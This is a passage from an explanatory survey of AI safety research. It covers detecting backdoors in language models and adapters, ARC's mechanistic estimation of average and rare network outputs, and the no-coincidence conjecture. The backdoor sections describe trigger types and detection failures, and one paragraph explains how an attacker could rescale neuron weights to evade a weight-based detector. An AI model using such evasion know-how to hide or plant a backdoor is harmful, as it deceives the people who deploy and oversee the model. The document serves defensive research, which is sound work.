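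It also depends on the model leaking its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger is an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. An obsessive tone is a harder case than a fixed phrase, and sampling without a prompt may leak less than sampling with Microsoft's chat markers.

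Other attempts have had similar trouble with triggers that are ideas. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows what the backdoor does and only needs to find what triggers it, such as the year being 2028. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that produce the bad behaviour, then interpreted those changes. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, found that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

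### Recognising a backdoor and switching it off

A *probe* is a simple classifier that detects a behaviour from a model's internal activity while it runs. The further the activity lies along a particular direction, the more likely the behaviour. Reese and colleagues report results for probes that detect the triggers in 40 language models from TrojAI. The average AUROC was 0.94, using the best layer for each trigger. It was 0.998 if the model had learned to give the attacker's response immediately after the trigger, and 0.87 if the response could come anywhere later. However, the probes were trained on prompts containing the trigger, which a defender would not normally have.

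Anthropic's post "Simple probes can catch sleeper agents" described a probe whose direction is found without using the trigger, from the model's reactions to a handful of general questions. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested in *Ghost Hunt* whether the same direction could switch a backdoor off. They used *steering*, which pushes a model's internal activity along a chosen direction while it runs, on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along the probe's direction worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself did better.

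The probe may still work as a detector, because a signal can reveal a behaviour without causing it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger, and decomposed their activity into simpler features. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other features, later in the computation, suppressed the switch.

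### Backdoors of an unfamiliar kind

Most of the best results come from tests in which the detector had already seen the same kind of backdoor. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on kinds it had not seen. The detector examines *adapters*, small sets of weights that people download and add to a language model to specialise it. It computes the singular values of the change that an adapter makes to each part of the model's attention layers. It then summarises each list of values in 16 numbers, including their total size and how much the largest one dominates, and a linear classifier uses these numbers to decide whether the adapter contains a backdoor.

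They drew on a public library of 13,300 adapters. For Llama-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the results were as follows:

| What was new to the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the individual adapters | 0.999 |
| The size of the adapter | 0.96–1.00 |
| The attack, on a task of classifying news | 0.88–1.00 |
| The attack, on a task of following instructions | 0.64 |
| The type of adapter, if closely related to known types | 0.99–1.00 |
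| The type of adapter, if it was AdaLoRA | 0.26 |

AdaLoRA decides during training how much capacity to give each part of the adapter. An AUROC of 0.26 means that the detector usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. The weights contained a usable signal, because the detector separated AdaLoRA adapters perfectly after training on some. Without that training, it used a rule that was backwards for AdaLoRA, and a user cannot know that in advance.

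Pitzalis and colleagues' detector did better than two others on new attacks. When they left out each of four news attacks in turn, their detector averaged 0.94. PEFTGuard, which reads the raw weights, averaged 0.84, though its training reached a 24-hour limit and it might have improved with more time. The method from *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which reads a single layer, averaged 0.47. Results within one collection can therefore be misleading. For example, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that the size of the weight changes alone perfectly separates clean from backdoored adapters, but only in one set of adapters for one small model.

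TrojAI's organisers saw the same pattern when they ran detectors from each of three early image competitions on networks from the other two. Most detectors that did well in their own round did worse in the others, although one team's entries generalised better over time. New methods of inserting backdoors also keep appearing. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one called Lazarus, which makes small changes to a model and needs no retraining. Pitzalis and colleagues tested their detector on adapters that had been backdoored through training, so their results do not show how well it would recognise such an edit.

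### Why these successes do not contradict the hardness theorems

A detector learns how clean networks differ from networks backdoored in certain ways. The theorems on undetectable backdoors concern an attacker who can choose any method. A detector can therefore catch nearly every backdoor of a familiar kind even if there is another kind that no efficient detector can catch.

One of the TrojAI detectors, from a team at the University of California, San Diego, depends heavily on which images the attacker wants misclassified. The last layer of a classifier has a row of weights for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the largest weighted sum. If the trigger must send any image to the attacker's class, training tends to give that class's row unusually large positive weights. The detector therefore adds up each row and checks whether one total stands out.

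Suppose the totals are 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 8.0, and that 6.0 of the last total comes from one ReLU neuron that responds to the trigger. The attacker can multiply that neuron's incoming weights and bias by 30 and divide its outgoing weights by 30 without changing the network's function. The neuron then contributes only 0.2 to the row, so the row's total drops to 2.2. An inspector could look for large incoming weights instead, but the attacker could then try to disguise those.

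The experiments suggest that attackers who only add bad examples to the training data often leave a trace, and the theorems do not rule this out.

The experiments did not test these tools against an attacker determined to evade them. The second backdoor in the *Weight Oracles* table comes closest, since its training penalised the statistics that simple detectors use. This lowered the AUROC of the attention measure from 0.93 to 0.80, but the attacker was not trying to fool the oracle itself. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test an attacker who imitates the singular values of clean adapters. The Oxford researchers did not test their oracle on the language-model backdoors that Draguns and colleagues built from cryptographic circuits in 2024, and they leave this problem to future work.

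### False alarms

Even a detector that achieves its reported accuracy can be hard to use if tampering is rare, because most of its alarms will be false. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a detector catches all of these but also flags 10% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag all 100 with backdoors and 9,990 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The Weight Oracle, which catches 94% of backdoored models and flags 20% of clean ones, would raise 94 real alarms and 19,980 false ones, so about one alarm in 200 would be real.

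For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. Small tests cannot establish a rate that low. If a detector flags none of 50 clean networks, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean networks with no false alarms. The user also has to choose the threshold for flagging a network in advance. Pitzalis and colleagues set theirs using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, so, as they point out, their accuracy figures do not predict accuracy in practice.

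A detector with many false alarms can still narrow the search. In the first example, it cuts the number of models to examine closely from 100,000 to 10,090 without missing any backdoored ones. Reese and colleagues suggest following this screening with trigger inversion, which is slower but produces evidence that anyone can check by running the model. Trigger inversion will also find some triggers that nobody planted. TrojAI's researchers found that models that nobody has tampered with often pick up similar weaknesses from accidental patterns in their data, such as cows always standing on grass, and an attacker can exploit these weaknesses too.

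## Can average and rare behaviour be computed from the weights without running the network?

For wide networks with random weights and only a few layers, an algorithm can estimate the average output from the weights alone, with less computation than it takes to run the network on random inputs. It can also estimate the probability of some outputs too rare to turn up in a sample. The known methods get worse as networks get deeper, and in trained networks they have worked only on tiny examples.

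### Exact and approximate averages

The average output of a ReLU neuron with weights 3 and 4 and no bias can be computed exactly if its two inputs are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ is then also Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of ReLU(*z*) over a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

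Sampling is much less efficient here. The neuron's output has a standard deviation of about 2.92, so the mean of 100 random runs is typically off by about 0.29. Getting the error down to 0.001 would take about 8.5 million runs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, trace such formulas back at least to a 1999 paper by Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a feedforward network.)

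The average output of a network with one hidden layer is no harder to compute, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, even if the neurons are correlated. For example, the earlier network built from a 3-SAT formula outputs *y*, the number of the formula's three clauses that are true. Each clause is false on one of the eight possible inputs, so the average of *y* is 3 − 3/8 = 2.625.

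The difficulty starts with the second hidden layer. Passing *y* through another neuron, ReLU(*y* − 2), gives a network that outputs 1 if all three clauses are true and 0 otherwise. Its average is 5/8, because five of the eight inputs satisfy the formula. For any formula with *n* variables, multiplying the average of the network built this way by 2ⁿ gives the number of inputs that satisfy the formula.

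The class *#P* ("sharp-P") contains problems that ask how many quickly checkable proofs of "yes" an NP question has. A problem is *#P-hard* if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in #P. Counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula is #P-hard, so computing a network's exact average output over all strings of 0s and 1s is too. Both problems are at least as hard as any problem in NP, because if you know how many solutions a formula has, you know whether it has any.

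An average is much easier to approximate than to compute exactly. For a network that outputs 0 or 1, the mean over 10,000 random inputs is typically within 0.005 of the true average, however many inputs the network has. But no feasible amount of sampling can distinguish an average of 0 from one of 2⁻³⁰⁰, and a general method for doing so would solve 3-SAT. Reading the weights can't remove that worst-case difficulty, but it might match the accuracy of sampling with less computation.

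### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that includes Paul Christiano and Jacob Hilton, conjectures that reading the weights can always do about as well as sampling, given the right hints. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls this the *matching sampling principle*. It says that every architecture has an estimating algorithm with the following property. For any weights, there is an *advice string*, at most a constant factor longer than the weights, that points out structure in the network and lets the algorithm meet three conditions for every error tolerance ε:

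- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what the mean of 1/ε² random runs achieves on average.
- It is *mechanistic*, meaning that it derives its estimate from the structure of the network and does not assume that unseen inputs behave like the ones it has tried.

ARC has no formal definition of the last condition, but gives an example. Suppose a rough calculation from the weights suggests that a network's average output is 0, yet the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the 100 inputs it had checked and return 100/2ⁿ, unless the advice string contained a reason for the other inputs to behave the same way.

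An advice string could make the task trivial by containing the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network an additional input, the context, and requires the algorithm to estimate the average output for a random context. There are far too many contexts for the advice string to list an answer for each, so it has to describe structure that helps with all of them. The error condition applies on average over contexts.

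ARC's argument for the principle is that whatever a sample can detect must have a reason. Suppose a Boolean circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a rough calculation says 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible reason is that different gates reuse the same inputs and are therefore correlated, which advice can point out. Another is that the output depends on only ten of the bits, and happens to be 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. That percentage may have no deeper explanation, but the advice can name the ten bits, and the algorithm can then run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations. (A related conjecture, the no-coincidence conjecture, concerns whether such explanations always exist.)

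In the ten-bit example, with time for only 512 runs, reading the structure has little advantage over sampling, which is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. The advantage can be much larger in other cases. Suppose a harmful output requires three independent conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million runs in total, and multiplying the estimates gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ for the harmful output. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to produce that output once.

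Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It implies, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies.

### How cumulant propagation works

ARC's main method for random networks is *cumulant propagation*. It summarises the outputs of each layer with numbers called cumulants, and calculates the cumulants of one layer from those of the layer before. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means. The second-order cumulants are their variances and the covariances of each pair. Third-order cumulants involve three neurons at a time, and so on. One can define them all by splitting the average of a product into groups:

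- E[*XY*] = κ(*X*)κ(*Y*) + κ(*X*, *Y*)
- E[*XYZ*] = κ(*X*)κ(*Y*)κ(*Z*) + κ(*X*)κ(*Y*, *Z*) + κ(*Y*)κ(*X*, *Z*) + κ(*Z*)κ(*X*, *Y*) + κ(*X*, *Y*, *Z*)

Here E is the average and κ is a cumulant. All cumulants of third order and higher are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a layer's distribution is from Gaussian.

Take a network whose first layer is *h*₁ = ReLU(3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂) and *h*₂ = ReLU(5*x*₁), and whose output is ReLU(*h*₁ − *h*₂). A second-order calculation goes as follows:

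1. *Inputs.* Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and all their other cumulants are 0.
2. *First weights.* Each covariance of the sums adds up products of two weights and a covariance of the inputs. The covariance of the two sums is 3 × 5 × 1 = 15, since *x*₁ is the only input they share. Both variances are 25. (For third-order cumulants, the products contain three weights.) This step is exact.
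3. *First activation.* A *Hermite expansion* replaces the ReLU by a polynomial that fits it best where the bell curve is highest. For a standard deviation of 5, it starts 1.99 + 0.5*z* + 0.04(*z*² − 25). Terms of different degrees are uncorrelated, so the covariance *C* = 15 before the activation leads to a simple series for the covariance after it: *C*/4 + *C*²/(4π × 25) + *C*⁴/(48π × 25³) + … = 3.75 + 0.72 + 0.02 + …, or about 4.49.
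4. *Second weights.* The difference *h*₁ − *h*₂ has mean 0. Each of the two neurons has a variance of 8.52, so the variance of the difference is 8.52 + 8.52 − 2 × 4.49 = 8.06, and its standard deviation is 2.84.
5. *Second activation.* If the difference were Gaussian, the average output would be 2.84/√(2π) = 1.13.

The true average is 0.89. The estimate is too high because *h*₁ − *h*₂ is far from Gaussian. The difference is exactly 0 whenever both sums in the first layer are negative, which happens 35% of the time. Including higher-order cumulants corrects for such deviations. The deviations are also smaller in wide networks, because each sum combines hundreds of outputs and is therefore closer to Gaussian.

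The variance of 8.52 in step 4 needs a different calculation. A variance is a neuron's covariance with itself, so one could put *C* = 25 into the same series, but the first three terms give 6.25 + 1.99 + 0.17 = 8.41, which is noticeably too low. In a wide network, the correlation between two different neurons is typically about 1/√*n* for *n* neurons per layer, or 1/16 at width 256, so each extra factor of *C* makes a term much smaller and a few terms are enough. But a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so cutting the series short causes the same relative error at any width.

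The same problem affects every cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once. Wu and colleagues solve it by also expanding powers of the activation function. The average of ReLU(*z*)² over a bell curve with mean 0 is half the curve's variance, or 12.5 here. Subtracting the squared mean of ReLU(*z*) gives its variance, 12.5 − 3.98 = 8.52. If the highest order they track is odd, they also carry forward one number that summarises the next order. When they left out both adjustments, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

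### Faster than sampling on random networks

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs for a mean squared error of ε², and each run takes about *n*² steps per layer, for a total of order *n*²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that cumulant propagation can achieve the same error in time of order *n*/ε². For a width of 1,000 and ε² of one in a million, that is about 10⁹ steps instead of 10¹², ignoring constant factors. They also found a factorised form of the third-order cumulants that needs only about *n*² numbers, instead of the *n*³ (17 million at width 256) that would seem necessary.

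The theorem has several conditions:

- The weights are independent random numbers from a bell curve, and the guarantee is an average over such networks.
- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials. Wu and colleagues expect the proof to extend to others, and used ReLU in most of their experiments.
- The target ε² is no larger than about 1/*n*², and no smaller than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Without the upper limit, their proof shows only that the method matches sampling.

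The algorithm estimates the average output of the particular network whose weights it receives. Most theory about wide random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights, so it gives little information about any single network.

In experiments at width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With four hidden layers, they beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some places by a factor of more than 100. Spreading the sample inputs more evenly, a standard technique, improved on plain sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

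These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the programs often take longer to run than sampling does, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them.

With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling when it included fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for *L* hidden layers of width *n* and cumulants up to order *K*, the mean squared error relative to the output's variance is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)ᴷ. If so, doubling the depth can multiply a third-order method's error by eight, and doubling the width too would cancel the increase. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit, or on narrow networks when the required error is very small.

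### Rare outputs

*Low probability estimation* means estimating how often an output occurs when it is too rare to find by sampling. Wu and colleagues tested their method on the probability that a neuron in the fourth hidden layer has a sum above 3. They gave it about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many samples, an event with a probability well below 1 in 5,695 usually doesn't occur, and sampling does worse than guessing zero.

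Third-order cumulant propagation had a typical relative error of less than 30% even for probabilities 100 times lower, around two in a million. It remained better than sampling and three other methods down to probabilities of around two in 100 million. Its advantage over sampling grows as the event gets rarer.

In these tests, the rare event is an unusually large value from a nearly Gaussian distribution. A trigger has a different structure, but its probability can still be easy to calculate if that structure is visible. If a neuron is active only when 100 independent 0-or-1 inputs are all on, and each is on with probability 1/2, the neuron is active with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the test for the trigger compares the 128-bit output of a one-way function with a stored number, an estimator could treat the output as random bits and return 2⁻¹²⁸. That is accurate enough for an average over random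 inputs, and it doesn't require finding the trigger or knowing whether one exists. But the estimate is of little use if an attacker chooses the input.

In 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two ways to estimate how often small, trained transformer language models produce a rare output. One extrapolates from the distribution of the model's internal activity. The other searches for inputs that produce the output, then corrects the estimate for having searched. Both were more accurate than plain sampling. The search method was the more accurate of the two, but it requires running the model.

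ARC wants such estimates mainly for training. Ordinary training adjusts a network using sampled examples, so it may never encounter a very rare dangerous event. Training could instead reduce a mechanistic estimate of the event's probability. As a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by minimising an estimate of the difference between them. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

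### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better methods. Contestants had to write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of every neuron for Gaussian inputs. Any method was allowed, including sampling, but ARC said when announcing the contest that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

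The networks in Phase 1 were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers therefore changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep for Phase 2 to make cumulant propagation more competitive. In both phases, the budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of each network. A program's score was its mean squared error in the final layer multiplied by the share of the budget it used, with any share below 10% counted as 10%. Lower scores were better.

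*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) compares the methods that many Phase 1 contestants published. Some of the strongest contestants ran the network on 66,048 carefully chosen inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so one can average over the input's length exactly and only has to sample its direction. These contestants used a very evenly spread set of directions from coding theory. One of them proved that, for an idealised very wide network, no other fixed set of that size with positive weights could reduce the expected error by more than about 0.02%.

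Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, combined such directions with a calculation from the weights. Their program estimates the averages at layer 9 analytically, compares them with the averages from its sample, and uses the difference to correct the final result for how unrepresentative the sample is. The correction reduced the mean squared error by 17.6%, so most of the accuracy still came from sampling. The team's separate extension of cumulant propagation, which used no samples, scored worse than plain sampling.

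In *Everything we tried*, the Phase 2 contestant 504aldo reports much more success with an analytic method, third-order cumulant propagation, which scored about 200 times better than sampling. The published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so 504aldo made it fit by compressing the record of how earlier layers depart from a Gaussian. 504aldo then halved the error by approximating part of the fourth-order cumulants from the covariances, with one fitted number per layer. Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

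*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 mixture that weights a covariance calculation at 75% and a sample at 25%. The mixture improved on its baseline by about 25%, far less than third-order cumulants did.

| Method | Phase 1 score (× 10⁻⁷) | Phase 2 score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 6.5 | About 12 |
| Cumulant propagation | 16.5 (Team Puffi) | 0.054 (504aldo) |
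| Evenly spread directions | 0.97 | – |
| Mixture | 0.91 (Team Puffi) | 3.0 (*Complementary Errors*) |
| Public leader, method unpublished | 0.18 | About 0.03 on 10 September |

These scores come from public test networks, while the final ranking depends on a separate run on new ones. In Phase 1, a rescoring of the public leaderboard removed two entries whose much lower scores no published technique could explain. The method of the entry that then took first place is unpublished. 504aldo was in about tenth place on 10 September, so several contestants had found better methods. The Phase 2 leaders have not published theirs, so it is unclear whether the winning methods in that phase avoid sampling.

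Depth and width explain most of the reversal between the phases. The ratio of depth to width, *L*/*n*, is 1/8 for the Phase 1 networks and 1/64 for the Phase 2 networks. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the earlier version of the census, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32. One contestant found that errors in the estimated means stay the same size from layer to layer, so each layer's errors add to those of the layers before.

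jamesrahenry also compared a simple analytic method with sampling at equal cost, for several widths and depths. Sampling overtook it before depth 24 at width 64 and at about depth 32 at width 256, but only at depth 48 or beyond at width 1,024. ARC's expectation may still prove right about the best possible algorithm, but at the depth of Phase 1 nobody has published an analytic method that beats good sampling.

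### What training changes

An estimator can safely ignore most high-order cumulants when the weights are random, because nothing makes any particular one large, but training can make specific ones large. Suppose neurons *a* and *b* each output 1 or −1 at random, and training has produced a neuron *c* that outputs their product. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero. An estimator that treats all three as independent would predict that they all output 1 on an eighth of inputs. The true share is a quarter, because *c* is always 1 when *a* and *b* are. The third-order cumulant of *a*, *b* and *c* is 1, and an estimator that includes it gets the right answer.

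The same pattern can involve more neurons. If the product of ten such neurons is always 1 and any nine of them are independent, every cumulant below the tenth order that involves more than one of them is zero. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, so an estimator cannot check them all. An advice string could specify the relevant group.

ARC suspects that advice of this kind would be enough to extend cumulant propagation to trained networks, and that an algorithm could build up the advice during training. The advice could instead describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, but ARC doubts that this works quite as stated. For example, if a network first computes a one-way function of its own weights, the estimator may need a short description of the function's output, not of the weights.

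ARC has come closest with a network that has one very wide hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and only the second is trained. The advice is the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on estimating the average output from these coefficients, but it still had no efficient way to sum the resulting series unless the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

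### Networks with a few hundred weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, shows that the problem is hard even for small networks. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. Its networks are *recurrent*, meaning they read the list one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each one.

The smallest of those ARC describes has two hidden neurons and ten parameters, and reads two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. ARC worked out a set of weights that does this perfectly. If the hidden neurons are *p* and *q*, both starting at 0, each new number *x* changes them to

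- *p*′ = ReLU(*x* − *p* + *q*)
- *q*′ = ReLU(−*x* + *p* − *q*).

At the end, the network chooses the first position if *p* is larger than *q*, and the second otherwise. For the list (3, 1), the neurons' values are 3 and 0 after the first number. After the second, they are ReLU(1 − 3) = 0 and ReLU(−1 + 3) = 2, so the network correctly chooses the second position.

The trained network does almost the same thing, but two pairs of numbers that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. ARC used this difference to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

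ARC also has a stricter test for full understanding, called *surprise accounting*. It counts, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation relies on or leaves unexplained, and compares the total with how strongly training selected the weights. For this network, the total is about 40 bits, of which 22 come from the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly selected the weights about that strongly, so it regards the network as fully understood.

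The results get worse quickly as the networks grow:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

For the two smaller networks, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the network is linear. It also used approximate symmetries of the 32-parameter network to reduce the work. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this approach is infeasible for the 432-parameter network.

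ARC did find out what some of that network's 16 hidden neurons do. One neuron stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds it. For the list 5, 3, 8, they end at 5 and 3, which add up to the maximum of 8. Both treat negative numbers as zero. Two more neurons each track the maximum with one earlier number left out, minus the latest number. Another tracks the maximum of all the numbers so far, minus the latest number. ARC also built a network by hand that uses maxima with one number left out, and it reached 99% accuracy with 22 hidden neurons.

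But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade one. It also did not work out how the errors in its approximate descriptions combine. So the partial explanation does not give a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC says matching the performance of sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough. The network has so few weights that its size alone can't be the obstacle.

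### Proofs instead of estimates

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. A proof that runs the model on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but its length grows exponentially with the input length. They used their understanding of how the models work to write much shorter proofs, but these generally gave weaker bounds. A more accurate understanding led to tighter bounds.

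They identified the accumulation of small, unexplained errors as a key obstacle. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 effects, each of which could change the result by up to 0.01 in either direction. A proof must cover the case where they all change the result in the same direction, for a total error of 1. A mechanistic estimate can be based on the presumption that they are independent and partly cancel, so the total is typically no more than about 0.1. This makes estimates far more precise than proofs when the presumption is right. If training or an attacker has lined the errors up, the estimate can be badly wrong, while the proof's bound still holds.

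## Does every surprising property of a network have a short explanation?

Nobody knows whether every surprising property of a network has a short explanation. ARC's estimators depend on something like this being true, because an advice string can only describe structure that exists. ARC has therefore stated it as a precise conjecture about Boolean circuits, and Dunbar and Aaronson have adapted that conjecture to neural networks. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or refutation of either version.

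### Coincidences in mathematics

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) discusses why mathematicians are confident of some things they cannot prove. For example, they believe that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π, although nobody can rule out that all the digits are 0 or 1 from some point on. Gowers explains this confidence with a *no-coincidence principle*: every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there would have to be a reason, and almost any reason Gowers can imagine would have produced a visible bias within the first million digits.

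Some apparent coincidences have reasons. The number *e* to the power π√163 is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which is within a million-millionth of a whole number. Number theorists can explain this by writing it as 640,320³ + 744 plus some extremely small terms.

An explanation of a surprising property need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but when ARC discussed this example in 2025, the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

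### The conjecture for circuits

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* applies the idea to *reversible* circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. Each circuit has 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. An input is a "hit" if it ends in *n* zeros and its output does too. The property *P*(*C*) is that the circuit *C* has no hits.

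The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm *V*, the *verifier*, which receives a circuit and an advice string, accepts or rejects, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit *C* for which *P*(*C*) is true, some advice string of polynomial length makes *V* accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice string exists.

ARC suggests building a random circuit from *n*² layers. Each layer divides the 3*n* wires at random into groups of three and passes each group through a gate chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible three-bit gates.

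For *n* = 10, a circuit has 30 input bits, and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs behave like random strings, each has a 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of being a hit, so we would expect about 1,024 hits. The chance of no hits is about *e*⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. For general *n*, it is about *e* to the power −2ⁿ.

The conjecture is about larger *n*. At *n* = 10, there are up to about 10⁷⁸⁴⁸ ways to build a circuit, so many circuits could satisfy *P*(*C*) by luck. At *n* = 20, the chance of a circuit doing so falls to about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰, and there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits, so we would not expect even one to satisfy *P*(*C*) by luck. Any circuit that does satisfy it should therefore have some structure that explains why.

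The circuit that negates every bit clearly satisfies *P*(*C*), since an input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that ends in *n* ones. An advice string could point out that the last *n* output bits are the negations of the last *n* input bits.

Other kinds of structure make *P*(*C*) more likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2*n* without any visible pattern. The first *n* bits then have no effect on whether an input is a hit. For *n* = 10, that leaves 1,024 separate cases, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a hit, so about 37% of such circuits have no hits. *V* has to accept these. If nothing else distinguishes them from the other 63%, *V* will accept those too. The conjecture permits this because hardly any random circuits leave their first *n* bits unchanged. *V* accepting a circuit therefore indicates a reason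 why *P*(*C*) might be true, but doesn't prove it.

### Simpler versions that failed

ARC first studied graphs rather than circuits. Hilton describes graphs with three groups of *n* points and random links between the groups. With 10,000 points in each group and a 1% chance of each link, there are about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand, so well over ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC proved that a short advice string can always explain such an excess to a verifier that has too little time to count the triangles. But the reason a short explanation always exists was relatively uninteresting, and ARC moved on to circuits because they can contain much richer structure.

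The first version for circuits used ordinary Boolean circuits with one output bit, and the surprising property was that the output is always 1. A verifier could ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1. The property is also often unsurprising, because ordinary gates lose information and, in some natural distributions, most deep random circuits give the same output for every input.

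ARC then tried circuits with 2*n* input bits and *n* output bits that never output *n* zeros. Sampling cannot settle whether a circuit has this property, because even a random function outputs *n* zeros only about once in 2ⁿ runs. Deep random circuits still tended to become constant, which reversible circuits cannot do because they never give the same output for two inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson cite a 2025 proof by Gay and colleagues that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent.

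### Why 99% and not 100%

Deciding whether *P*(*C*) is true is coNP-hard. ARC's proof takes any Boolean circuit *D* with *n* input bits and builds a reversible circuit *C* whose input is three blocks of *n* bits, *x*, *y* and *z*. *C* leaves its input unchanged if *D*(*x*) = 1 and negates every bit of *z* if *D*(*x*) = 0. So when *z* is all zeros, the output ends in *n* zeros exactly when *D*(*x*) = 1. *P*(*C*) is therefore true exactly when no input makes *D* output 1, and deciding that is coNP-complete.

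If *V* had to reject every circuit that has a hit, any advice string that made it accept would prove *P*(*C*). Every problem in coNP would then have short proofs for its "yes" answers, so NP would equal coNP. Hilton says that ARC, like most theorists, thinks NP and coNP are not equal.

Allowing errors on 1% of random circuits makes the verifier's task much easier. Hilton points out that *V* could start by counting the gates of each type. A circuit with an unusual mix might have some hidden structure, and *V* can accept it without further checks because so few random circuits have such a mix.

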